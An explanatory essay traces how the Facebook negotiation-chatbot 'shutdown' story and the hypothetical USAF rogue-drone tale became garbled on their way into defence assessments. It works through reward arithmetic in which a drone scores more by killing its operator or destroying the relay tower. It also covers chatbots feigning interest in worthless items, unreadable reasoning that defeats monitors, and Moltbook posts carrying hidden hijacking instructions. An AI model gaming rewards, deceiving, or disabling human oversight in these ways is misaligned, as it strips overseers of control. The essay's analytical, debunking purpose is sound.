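# How Garbled AI Incident Stories Reach National Defence Assessments

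## Incident stories, threat assessments and the route between them

An incident story is a short account of one AI episode, told to support a general claim about AI, and two of the best-known examples are wrong.

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained chatbots to negotiate. They kept one of the two models fixed because updating both led to "divergence from human language". In the garbled version of this story, Facebook shut down a pair of chatbots in 2017 because they had invented a private language and frightened their makers.

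In the other story, the US Air Force ran a simulation in which an AI drone killed its operator for interfering with the mission. Nobody ran this simulation. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, whose conference talk started the story, later said that he "mis-spoke" and had described a thought experiment from outside the military. The Daily Kos article *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reprinted his correction.

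Both stories are garbled, meaning that retelling has changed them in ways that would mislead a reader about what happened or why. The drone episode did not happen, while the Facebook version is roughly right that the chatbots' language drifted but wrong about the motive.

Still, each story involves a real technical problem in alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. The Facebook team used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error with a numerical reward for results (here, the value of the items a chatbot ended up with). When nothing rewards staying readable, a trained system's messages can move away from ordinary human language, a change researchers call language drift. The imaginary drone is a case of specification gaming, which means earning the reward as written while defeating its purpose. Its training rewards destroying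 missile sites, so it attacks the human who sometimes forbids a strike.

Some of the sound evidence about alignment comes from stress tests, artificial scenarios that researchers build to find out whether they can make a model misbehave. These tests do not measure how often the model misbehaves in use. If a retelling leaves out the word "artificial", the result reads like news of a real event. The only protection against that is provenance, the chain of sources from a claim back to the first record of the event.

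### Five kinds of defence document

The phrase "defence chiefs warn" would be fair in a headline about perhaps one or two of the documents below, though a headline writer could use it for any of them.

A threat assessment is an official judgement, usually by an intelligence service or defence ministry, of dangers to a country. One example is the Annual Threat Assessment, which the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published in March and calls its "official evaluation". Congress requires it by law, and the National Intelligence Council, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), prepares it with all the agencies. It looks mainly at the coming year. It carries the agencies' collective authority on matters of fact, but the Intelligence Community, by its own account, "does not make policy recommendations".

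The written sourcing rules are demanding. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including a source's access, motivation and possible bias, and to keep information separate from their own assumptions and judgements. They must express probabilities in fixed terms, such as "likely" for 55 to 80 per cent and "almost certainly" for 95 to 99. A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, governs sourcing in the products they circulate.

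The AI section of the 2026 assessment names no source for any of its statements, so a reader without a security clearance cannot tell where they came from. The section also contains no incident stories, but there is now more room for them. Defense One reported in *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) that AI is far more prominent in the 2026 edition than in those of 2024 and 2025. Officials can also tell such stories when they present the assessment. At the Senate hearing on it, Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, described a data-extortion operation from the previous August whose perpetrators had used "an AI tool", and offered it as a sign of things to come.

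A foresight report studies possible long-term futures to help planners, and often carries a disclaimer that it is not government policy. Britain's is *Global Strategic Trends*, now in its seventh edition and looking out to 2055. The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC), then the Ministry of Defence's in-house think tank, led the research. According to the first page of the summary version (2024), the findings and deductions "do not represent the official policy of the UK government" or of the ministry. The programme also rests on the premise, stated in the introduction, that predicting the future is impossible. A journalist who writes "the Ministry of Defence predicts" on the basis of this report therefore misrepresents it both as the ministry's official view and as a prediction.

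Planners use the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* despite its disclaimer. In the same introduction, the ministry states that every edition since 2003 has informed top-level documents, including the National Security Strategy and the National Risk Assessment. On the report's official web page, officials call the seventh edition "an important body of evidence" for the Strategic Defence Review, which the government later published in 2025. A garbled story can spread when planners use the findings, even though they are not binding.

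In the checklist of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Writers' Handbook* (2023), the editors ask DCDC's writers for full and accurate references, and they set a format for each type of source, including online articles. An authorising officer, usually the centre's director or a one-star officer, signs off the publication. The handbook leaves the process of developing a publication to other guides, so it does not cover all of the ministry's quality control. But its referencing rules are about form, and a full and accurate reference to a mistaken news story would satisfy them.

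The handbook also covers concept notes, which are military documents that explore how forces might operate in future, before anyone has settled the doctrine. They are closer to decisions than foresight reports are. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), on how people and AI systems might fight together, was published "as directed by the Chiefs of Staff". Its stated purpose is to guide force development and help frame policy on automation and autonomy. The ministry writes that it intends its newer series of joint capability concept notes to influence the conduct of operations. Concept notes are still not doctrine. On its *Joint Doctrine* page, the ministry describes only joint doctrine publications as "fully endorsed UK national doctrine".

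Parliamentary reports come from politicians. In Britain, a departmental select committee of the House of Commons has up to 11 members, who choose a line of inquiry and gather written and oral evidence, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*. That evidence commonly comes from academics, think tanks, industry, lobby groups and interested individuals, according to the Institute for Government's *Select committees*. Neither guide mentions a sourcing rule of the American kind, but committee reports usually include transcripts of the oral evidence, so it is important to check whether a drone story is a witness's claim or part of the committee's own assessment. A committee can make recommendations but can't force the government to follow them. The government undertakes to reply within about two months, but often takes longer.

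Finally, some papers by officers or institutes represent only their authors' views. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, published one with an American partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, on human-machine teaming. RUSI (2024) states that the views are the authors' own and not those of either body "or any other institution". *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper in a NATO research collection, gives an overview of work that the UK Ministry of Defence sponsored, but it carries a warning not to read it as the ministry's view. Sourcing in such papers depends on the author and the publisher. The papers have no official authority, but they can reach the ministry through the Global Strategic Partnership, a contract that, according to the ministry's *Defence Futures* page, brings in research from think tanks,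 academia and industry to support policy and strategy.

### The route in four steps

A story can get from an event to an official page in four steps, and each step invites a particular kind of change.

1. The first record is the paper, talk or log from the people who were there. It holds the qualifications that later versions may lose, but it can be wrong too. The Royal Aeronautical Society's own summary of Hamilton's talk, which Hasnain quotes in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, already had "one simulated test" in it. A hypothetical had become an event before any newspaper touched it.
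2. The press report is where to look for an added motive. A training setting makes a poor headline. A company in a panic makes a good one.
3. The institute or staff paper is where to look for a dropped qualification. Its author has perhaps one clause for the episode and a footnote to the press, and "in a scenario built for the purpose" is an easy phrase to cut. A correction on some other web page is easier still to miss.
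4. The official document is where a single case turns into a pattern. Its authors want a general statement about AI, so "a chatbot did this once" becomes "chatbots do this".

The pairing is loose, and any of the four changes can happen at any step. None of them requires bad faith, or even much carelessness. In the handbook, the Ministry of Defence asks its writers to aim for sentences of 15 to 20 words, avoid jargon, remove padding, and remember that a reader may have only three or four minutes. Writers may add vignettes, short examples "historical or recent", to bring a subject to life. The editors who review the draft are, by the handbook's account, not subject matter experts, and their job is to catch what is unclear. This is good advice, and most official prose would be better for it. But vignettes also give writers a place to put an incident story, and the push for clarity can lead writers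 and editors to cut the clumsy qualifying clauses that keep such a story true, because the garbled version is usually clearer than the accurate one.

Real documents do not always follow these steps in order. Walker and Smeddle (2024), in *Decision-making*, cite a CBS News item on whether AI is "advancing too quickly", which brings press reporting straight into a Ministry of Defence information note. The ministry released the series that includes this note "unedited", according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Command and control in the future* (2024). The ministry's full concept note, *Developing Command and Control* (2025), lists Walker and Smeddle's note among the publications that underpin it. An unbroken chain of citations therefore runs from an American broadcaster to a document issued at the direction of the Chiefs of Staff.

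The same list includes *Global Strategic Trends* and the 2018 note on human-machine teaming, which takes its context from an earlier edition of *Global Strategic Trends*. Because official documents draw on one another in this way, once a claim has entered one of them, a later writer can cite the ministry without seeing the original newspaper story.

### What counts as repetition

That chain shows only that the 2025 concept note drew on a paper with a CBS footnote. It does not show that anything CBS broadcast is in the concept note, much less that anybody designed a headquarters differently as a result.

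A document should count as repeating an incident story only if its own text contains the story, in words that readers can check. Citing another work that contains the story is not enough, and neither is a general remark that happens to fit. For example, the American agencies write in their 2026 threat assessment that it is "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". This may remind some readers of the drone story, but an intelligence service could have many other reasons for writing it, nearly all of them stronger than a misreported conference talk. If a document has some link to a story but does not contain it, the most one can claim is suspected repetition, and the claim needs that label every time.

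A claim that a story influenced a decision needs its own evidence, such as minutes of a meeting, testimony from an official who was there, or a decision paper that gives the story as a reason. A ministry could include the rogue drone story in an assessment and still buy the aircraft it had already planned to buy.

If a document does not contain the stories, that is also evidence, and it counts against the idea that they have shaped official thinking. But it applies only to the published text. In the foreword to the 2026 assessment, the National Intelligence Council offers policymakers further information "in a classified setting", and outsiders cannot see that material.

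## How Facebook's negotiation chatbots became a shutdown story

The chatbot story starts with a paper by Lewis and colleagues at Facebook's AI research laboratory and Georgia Tech, who wanted a program that could bargain with a person in ordinary English. They give language drift only a few sentences, describing it as a nuisance that came up in training and that they had found ways to prevent.

### Books, hats and balls

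In their game, two players see the same pool of five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and have to divide it between them. Each player has a private list of values, which adds up to 10 for the whole pool. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so they can't both score 10. They exchange messages until one marks the deal as done, and then each separately records who gets what. Both players score zero if their records conflict or if they give up, which the rules allow after ten turns.

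The researchers first paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, 15 cents a dialogue to play against each other, with a 5-cent bonus for a perfect score. This gave them 5,808 dialogues on 2,236 different sets of items and values. The dialogues averaged six or seven turns of about eight words each, and four in five ended in agreement.

The researchers next trained a neural network to imitate the dialogues by predicting each word from the words before it and the speaker's own values. The resulting chatbot was fluent but, in their words, "overly willing to compromise", so they trained it further with reinforcement learning in 4,086 simulated conversations. They also tried a planning method called rollouts. Before each turn, the program drafts ten possible messages, simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sends the message with the highest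 expected score.

The team then tested four versions of the chatbot on sets of items and values it had held back from training. Each pair of average scores below lists the chatbot's score first and its opponent's second, and a failed negotiation counts as zero.

| Version | Against the imitation chatbot | Against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
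| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Against the imitation chatbot, the extra methods paid off handsomely. Against people the picture is murkier. The version with both methods outscored its human partners, but it earned no more than plain imitation had. What changed is that the people did much worse. The chatbot tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, and many people chose to walk away with nothing. (The researchers had told them that they were playing against other people, and few seemed to notice otherwise.)

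### Why the wording drifts

Suppose the pool holds three books, two hats and one ball. Agent A values each book at 1, each hat at 3 and the ball at 1. Agent B values each book at 2, each hat at 1 and the ball at 2. The whole pool is worth 10 to each agent (3 + 6 + 1 for A, 6 + 2 + 2 for B). If A takes both hats and B takes the rest, A scores 6 and B scores 8. This is a good deal because neither could score more without the other scoring less.

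Agent A might write "I'd like the hats, you can keep everything else" in one run and "hats hats to me to me" in another. A scores 6 either way, as long as both agents record the same split.

The training rule works only from that score. After each conversation, it credits every word that A produced with

0.95^(T − t) × (r − μ)

where r is A's score, μ is the average score so far, T is the length of the conversation in words and t is the word's position in it. If the average so far is 5, a score of 6 earns the last word a credit of 1, and a word twenty places earlier a credit of about 0.36. Training then makes words with positive credit more likely in similar situations. Nothing in the formula concerns grammar, or whether a person could follow the conversation.

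The words still matter, since B, a program, has to respond to them and record the same split. If B is a fixed copy of the imitation chatbot, it responds sensibly only to text that resembles the human dialogues, so strange wording will usually lose A points. If B is learning as well, the two can adapt to each other's strange wording and drift away from English without losing points. Lewis and colleagues report only that the language diverged, not why, but this explanation follows from how they set up the game.

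As remedies, the researchers kept agent B fixed and put imitation back into agent A's training, with one update on the human dialogues after every four updates from reinforcement learning. Newspapers later described these changes as pulling the plug.

The remedies did not completely stop the chatbot's wording from changing. Perplexity, which is roughly how badly a model predicts what people actually wrote, rose from 5.47 for the imitation chatbot to 5.86 after reinforcement learning. The researchers caution that the increase may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English. They read the new sentences their model had produced and found the overwhelming majority fluent.

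### From the blog post to Fast Company

The first exaggeration, if it was one, came from the researchers themselves. In the paper, they had written only of divergence from human language. In the Facebook blog post announcing the work on 14 June 2017, Lewis and colleagues added that this happened "as the agents developed their own language for negotiating". That is a bigger claim, because messages can stop being good English without becoming a language, and the paper contains no analysis of what the strange messages meant.

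The early coverage was mostly calm. A news report of the same day, *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017), was about bargaining and digital assistants. Adrienne LaFrance of The Atlantic then picked out "a buried line" about the chatbots' language and saw in it "a remarkable glimpse at the future of language". Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) relayed this on 16 June and saw great potential for poetry. The Next Web's *Facebook’s AI accidentally created its own language* (2017), published on 19 June, said the bots had created their own language, "well, kinda", and described the result as "mostly gibberish".

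On 20 June LaFrance published a sample conversation that is not in the paper. In it, two bots called Bob and Alice trade lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me", which Alice keeps repeating. A Facebook spokesperson told LaFrance that conversations like this sometimes still ended in a deal.

LaFrance had also consulted the linguist Mark Liberman, who posted the full answers in Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*. Liberman compared the sample to the output of Google Translate when users feed it nonsense. The chatbots' system was, Liberman guessed, "a sort of PR stunt built on an experimental accident", and Liberman was willing to bet a substantial sum that nothing directly derived from it would be around in ten years. (The bet has until June 2027 to run.)

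Most later versions drew on a 14 July article in which Mark Wilson of Fast Company's design site asked whether people should stop AI from inventing languages they can't understand. Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* quotes Wilson's summary of what Facebook did when it noticed the new language: "Then they stopped it." This is true if "it" means the drift, but it is very easy to misread.

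Wilson did give the right reason, which was that the team wanted bots that could talk to people, as Lewis had explained. Dhruv Batra, another researcher, said "There was no reward to sticking to English language", and suggested that a bot might say "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. Later writers mistook Batra's example for a decoding of the Bob and Alice transcript. Two phrases in the long extract in Snopes's fact-check would also cause trouble. One is the claim that the researchers had "made a mistake in programming". The other is "generative adversarial network", a different technique in which one network produces fakes and a second tries to spot them.

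### Fear becomes the motive

Then Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg argued publicly about AI. On 15 July Musk told a conference of American governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation. On 24 July Zuckerberg called such talk "pretty irresponsible", and the next day Musk replied that Zuckerberg's knowledge of the subject was limited. The shutdown headlines began spreading on 30 July, according to the timeline in *How the story of Facebook shutting its AI*, by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM.

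The phrase "shut down" had already appeared in the headline of Digital Journal's *Researchers shut down AI that invented its own language*, a retelling of Wilson's article. The current text gives no sign that the researchers were afraid. It does say there was not yet enough evidence to tell whether invented languages could let machines overrule their operators, a concern that seems out of place for a program that negotiated how to divide items such as hats.

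On 28 July EEJournal, a trade site for electronics engineers, ran a teaser for that story under the title *Researchers shut down AI that invented its own language* (2017). According to the teaser, the researchers shut the system down because it "prompted concerns we could lose control of AI". Wilson's article had given a different reason, and Snopes found no hint of fear-mongering in it.

PC Gamer's *Facebook kills AI that invented its own language because English was slow* also cites Digital Journal, and describes the gibberish as "spooking" the researchers. Its subheading is about preventing a Skynet scenario, a reference to the AI that turns on humanity in the Terminator films. Yet the last paragraph gives the true reason, that Facebook wanted bots that could talk with people, so anyone who read to the end would have seen both explanations.

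BGR's *Facebook Engineers Panic, Pull Plug On AI* went further, reporting that engineers were "forced to pull the plug". Fox News republished the article, by Wehner (2017), under the same headline. The Fox News page is dated 26 September, although that may be the date of a later update.

The Indian coverage shows most clearly how the copying worked. BOOM found that most Indian outlets took the story from the news agency IANS, which cited a Tech Times report of 30 July. That report linked to an Inquisitr story of 29 July, which used the Bob and Alice transcript from Wilson's article. Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* is typical. It reported that Facebook had closed the system because "things got out of hand", days after Musk's remark about Zuckerberg. In fact, the researchers had dealt with the drift before the blog post of 14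 June, about six weeks before that remark. Gadgets 360's sentence about bots that began "to deviate from the scripted norms" matches The Next Web's June article almost word for word, but its report leaves out the words "kinda" and "mostly gibberish".

In Britain, The Independent reported on 31 July that Facebook "has shut down two artificial intelligences". Kirkpatrick (2017) copied this wording for a robotics site in *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking*. The same day, TechSpective's *Facebook AI Creates Its Own Language in Creepy Preview* (2017), whose headline Forbes also ran, said there was no cause for alarm but advised keeping a way to switch such systems off.

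The version in The Sun on 1 August matters most for defence. Beal and Jehring (2017), in *Facebook shuts off AI experiment*, quoted Kevin Warwick, a British professor of robotics, who called the episode a milestone and warned that with bots able to act physically, "particularly military bots, this could be lethal". Warwick was speculating about machines other than Facebook's chatbots, but his comment made a military application part of the story. A defence writer who came across it would not have needed to add one.

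### The corrections

Corrections came quickly. On 31 July Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" in a Facebook post, and said that changing an experiment's parameters is not the same as unplugging an AI. Lewis told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." Lewis explained that in some early experiments the team had rewarded the bots only for reaching their goal. When the bots stopped using English words as people do, the team stopped those experiments and added established techniques to reward proper English. Lewis said that if stopping them counted as "shutting down AI", every AI researcher did so whenever they stopped a job on a machine.

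Gizmodo compared the spread of the story to a game of telephone. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* quoted Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, who said the bots were "no more sentient than a bowl of noodles". The BBC explained that Facebook had stopped the bots because they were doing something the team did not want to study. Citi 97.3 FM, a Ghanaian radio station, reprinted the BBC piece as *The ‘creepy Facebook AI’ story that captivated the media* (2017). Quartz's *Facebook didn't kill its language-building AI because it was too smart* made the same point as the BBC in its headline.

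Several of the corrections contain errors. The Register blamed the gibberish on a "software bug", but the software did what the researchers had written it to do, and the reward they had set was incomplete. Gizmodo repeated Wilson's mistaken term "generative adversarial network". Quartz wrongly said the bots were dividing pears, an orange and an apple. The BBC said the team had programmed the bots to experiment with language to see how that affected their dominance in the discussion, which is nearly the reverse of what happened. All four were right about the motive, so their errors did much less harm than the original story. Still, a writer who relied on any of them instead of the paper would have got the technical cause wrong or missed it.

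Some outlets corrected themselves. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) now opens by saying that Facebook "abandoned an experiment", and a note adds that it had not done so out of fear. The headline still says the robots were shut down. IANS reported Batra's complaint on 2 August, and Business Standard carried the report as *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible*. That headline calls the episode a malfunction, although the article reports that the coverage was wrong. The readers' editor of The Hindu later wrote about the alarm the agency story had caused when the paper printed it.

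Wilson told BOOM that Facebook had reprogrammed the bots, and that this probably meant shutting them down for a moment. That seems fair, since the researchers stopped some training runs, which could be called a shutdown. But they did not end the project. Lewis and colleagues presented the work that September at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, and had already released the code and data. Two years later, *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019) used the same dialogues and reward to train new negotiators.

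In a Guardian essay quoted in the blog post *The unhinged discourse around AI*, Lipton complained that reporters had turned "interesting-ish research" into "sensationalized crap". But Lipton had also told The Register that large corporate laboratories were promoting their results in ways that most scientists would once have found unbecoming. Facebook's line about bots with their own language gives some support to this second criticism.

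### Drift in later models

Language drift is real and was not unique to Facebook. Ryan Lowe, then a research intern at OpenAI, told The Register that it was "a very general phenomenon", because a sort of Morse code is often more efficient than sentences when several programs have to cooperate on a narrow task. It is much less certain that Bob and Alice had an efficient code. The repeated words may have stood for quantities, as Batra's example suggests, or they may have been the kind of stuttering that badly trained text generators produce. Liberman thought there was too little information to tell.

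The problem matters more now than it did in 2017, because many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read that text for signs of misbehaviour. If training rewards only the final answer, nothing directly rewards a model for keeping its reasoning readable, much as nothing rewarded Facebook's bots for keeping their messages about hats readable. The Chinese company DeepSeek had this problem with R1-Zero, a model it trained by reinforcement learning without first having it imitate worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. For the successor, R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, which made performance slightly worse. Facebook had similarly solved its problem by making human-like language part of the training.

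Researchers do not agree on how serious the risk is. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity for safety and warned that more reinforcement learning could push it away from legible English. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI tested this later that year in *Monitoring Monitorability*, and found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not materially reduce how much a monitor could learn from a model's reasoning. That is reassuring about the models they tested, but it is little evidence about later models with heavier training. Readable text can also be misleading, so keeping a model to plain English solves only part of the problem.

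The 2017 paper contained another finding that better justified a worried headline, but few of the July stories made much of it. Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases in which their model first showed interest in an item that was worthless to it, then gave the item up as a "compromise". In one example, only the two hats had any value to the chatbot. It offered to give up the ball in return for everything else, including four books, then conceded the books and got both hats, scoring a perfect 10 points. Nobody had programmed this tactic. A model trained only to imitate the human players was unlikely to send deceptive messages, because the players had mostly been honest, but such messages could earn points. The researchers do not say how often this happened, and the behaviour requires no intention to deceive in any human sense. Quartz was one of the few outlets to suggest that this behaviour,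 and not the private language, might be the real concern.

### The story returns with Moltbook

The secret-language story came back in early 2026 with Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network where AI agents post and people can only watch. Some agents appeared to be discussing encrypted channels that humans could not read. One website reported that an AI was urging others to invent a secret language, and Musk announced "the very early stages of the singularity". For *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, Kahn (2026) went back to Batra, who felt that the 2017 panic was repeating itself.

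The Facebook and Moltbook stories resemble each other only in their headlines. Facebook's bots drifted into strange wording because training was changing them and did not penalise it. The models behind the Moltbook agents had finished training, so nothing on the site altered them. Kahn argues that they produced what a bot on a forum for bots would be likely to say, given training text full of science fiction and of people on Reddit asking to talk in private. He somewhat understates the role of reinforcement learning, which he describes as a tiny part of how such models learn; it is a considerably larger part for models that reason at length. But his main point holds, because even a model trained heavily with reinforcement learning does not learn a new code by posting on a website after training has ended.

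Batra added that the training text no doubt included coverage of the 2017 experiment, which would make the Moltbook posts "an echo of an echo of an echo". This is plausible, though nobody has traced any post to a specific article. A researcher who looked into the three most widely shared screenshots about agents communicating privately found that two led back to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and that the third showed a post that did not exist.

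Moltbook did pose real, if more mundane, dangers. The agents could act on their users' computers. One analysis found that 2.6 per cent of posts contained hidden instructions meant to hijack other agents, and the security firm Wiz found an open database containing 1.5 million access keys, 35,000 email addresses and private messages. Kahn also raises a longer-term possibility. If developers build agents that keep learning by reinforcement while they work with one another, those agents might well develop ways of communicating that people struggle to read. This would be much closer to the original experiment, because both sides of the conversation would be learning at once, as they were in the setup that Lewis and colleagues tried and gave up.

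## How a hypothetical drone became a reported simulation

Unlike the Facebook story, which grew out of a real experiment, the drone story grew out of a talk. The speaker issued a retraction about ten days later.

### From the talk to the headlines

The Royal Aeronautical Society, a professional body for aviation and space, held its Future Combat Air and Space Capabilities Summit in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke there and warned against relying too much on AI. He said it was easy to trick and came up with highly unexpected strategies for reaching its goal. He used the drone as an example of such a strategy.

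Tim Robinson and Stephen Bridgewater, who edit the Society's magazine, published a long summary of the event on 26 May. Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force’s ‘rogue’ AI took the* points out that only three paragraphs covered Hamilton's talk. Those paragraphs appear under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?" in the copy of the original text hosted by the reading app Readwise.

The drone in this account has to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gives the final go or no-go. Because the drone earns points for destroying sites and the operator sometimes refuses permission, it kills the operator. The trainers then take points away for this, so it destroys the communication tower that carries the operator's orders. The account quotes Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation" and, a little later, "We trained the system". Neither statement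 indicates that the episode was imaginary. Journalists who reported a simulated test were repeating what the Society had published.

The next paragraph of the summary is about another American officer, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Brown, who was working on a series of stories about future operations to help decision-makers think about new technology. The series is openly fiction, and Hamilton's drone would have fitted into it well. The director of DCDC, the British centre that writes *Global Strategic Trends*, Britain's main foresight report, was also at the summit, with an outline of possible worlds in 2050. There is no sign that the director heard Hamilton's talk or used the drone story.

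For five days hardly anyone noticed the summary. On 31 May people began posting screenshots of it on social media, and according to Sandboxx many of them omitted or missed that the episode had supposedly happened in a simulation. News headlines followed on 1 June. Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, according to Channel 4. Insider reported that a drone had "tried to attack its human operator", and Fox News that a "drone simulation kills operator". The Guardian (2023) opened with "a virtual test staged by the US military" and put the Air Force's denial in its closing lines. Technical readers could be misled too. Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the summary the same day and later added a note that it described a thought experiment.

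Most of these headlines said that the killing was simulated, but nobody had run a simulation. At 8:37 pm on 1 June, Vice's editors put quotation marks around "Kills" and added details to make clear that no human had died. These changes addressed the most alarming misreading but left in place the false claim that a simulation had been run.

### The denial and the correction

Insider published the Air Force's denial that night. Ann Stefanek, a spokesperson, said the service "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations", and that the colonel's comments "were taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal". Vice changed its story and headline at 12:55 am on 2 June to include the denial, and again at 7:30 am, after the Society sent a statement from Hamilton.

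The story was still becoming less accurate elsewhere. *Rogue Weapon* (Das, 2023), an article on the Indian news site Firstpost, had the headline "AI-enabled drone goes berserk, 'attacks and kills' its operator in US military", which didn't mention a simulation. The page is timestamped 15:08 Indian time on 2 June. If Vice's log is in New York time, that was nearly five hours after Vice had reported the denial.

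*AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation* (Dillard, 2023) quotes the Society's update of 2 June, in which Hamilton "admits he 'mis-spoke'". He said the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated". He also said "We've never run that experiment", and that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

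The two official explanations don't quite match, since taking the comments out of context would be the fault of the people who reported them, and mis-speaking would be Hamilton's. His repeated use of "we" in the quoted remarks supports his own version. "Anecdotal" is also an odd word for something that never took place, since an anecdote is normally about a real event.

Even the corrections changed the story. The Society had written that "one simulated test saw" a drone receive a mission, using "saw" as a figure of speech. In Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023), Hamilton "said he saw a simulated test". The figure of speech had apparently become a claim that he witnessed a test, in an article reporting that no test had taken place. An archive of edits to BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* shows a smaller change. The first version had Hamilton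 describing "a virtual scenario", and about three hours later this became "a simulation", which was closer to his words but a less accurate description of what had happened.

### A source with the right credentials

A careful reader who looked up who told the story would have found reason to believe it. Eddins, in *At Altitude*, an official Air Force page, introduces Hamilton as the service's AI test and operations chief, the commander of the 96th Operations Group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, an experimental test pilot, and a former director of the Air Force's AI accelerator at MIT. At the time of the talk, he was working on flight tests of self-flying F-16s. If the Air Force had run such a simulation, he would have been one of the people most likely to know.

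The story would therefore have passed an ordinary check of its source's authority. By the American analytic standards, Hamilton had excellent access and little obvious motive to invent an embarrassing failure in his own field. Tracing the story to its source would not have helped much before 2 June either, because the source was Hamilton himself.

The claim's content gave more reason for doubt than its source did. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was* treated the test as real at first, but its reporters noticed that nobody had said when it took place or what kind of simulated environment it used. The BBC reporter Zoe Kleinman spent several hours on the morning of 2 June speaking to defence and AI experts, all of whom were very sceptical. One thought that "important context" was missing. On 1 June, Defense News asked Hamilton's test wing for an interview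 and was told he was unavailable, according to Navy Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023).

On 2 June, The War Zone reasonably questioned the denial, since a press office at headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Eglin, especially one that ran entirely on computers. The Air Force also had good reason to want the story gone. But this doubt is much weaker because Hamilton, who commanded the operations group there and was the story's only source, also denied that the test happened. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) and Channel 4 both acknowledged that they could not check every simulation the military had run, and both found no evidence for this one. Doubting the claim doesn't require proof that no such test ever took place, because its only source now denies it and it never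 included a date, a program name or a log.

The fact-checkers disagreed about how to label the story. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed*, rated the claim "False". Reuters' *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* (2023) chose "Missing context" because an official had told the story. The two were judging slightly different claims. A colonel did say that a simulated drone had killed its operator, but that did not happen.

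### The reward calculation

Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible, and simple arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose there are ten missile sites, worth one point each, and the operator vetoes strikes on three. A drone that obeys scores seven points, but one that first removes the operator can also destroy the three vetoed sites and score ten.

Now suppose the drone loses P points for killing the operator. It then earns 10 − P by killing and 7 by obeying, so killing scores higher if P is below 3, the two tie at 3, and obeying scores higher above 3. But the drone can also stop the vetoes by destroying the tower, which carries no penalty and brings the score back to 10.

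| What the drone does | No penalty | Killing the operator costs 5 | Only approved strikes score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every veto | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Kills the operator first | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Destroys the tower first | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The designers could add a penalty for destroying the tower, and then for destroying whatever else carries the signal. Each penalty would also have to exceed the number of vetoes in any mission the drone might fly. A penalty of 5 is enough when the operator refuses three strikes, but if the operator refuses six, the drone earns 4 points by obeying and 5 by killing the operator.

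The last column of the table shows a better rule, under which a strike scores only if the operator has approved it. The drone then gains nothing by silencing the operator. But in the Society's summary, the human gives the final "go/no go". If the drone needed a "go", killing the operator would have left it without permission to fire at anything. The story therefore makes sense only if the drone could fire whenever the operator didn't object, or could ignore the need for permission.

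Readers of an aviation blog post, Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone* (2023), came up with some of these fixes on their own. One suggested letting the operator award the points, which is close to the approval rule. Another, who remarked that such systems "are not easy to design", proposed giving the drone more points for obeying a veto than for destroying a site. At 2 points per obeyed veto, the obedient drone earns 7 points for hits and 6 for obeyed vetoes, 13 in total, and has no reason to attack anyone. But an obeyed veto is now worth twice as much as a hit, so if the drone has any say in which targets it puts forward, it will do best by proposing ones the operator is sure to reject. Ten rejections would earn it 20 points.

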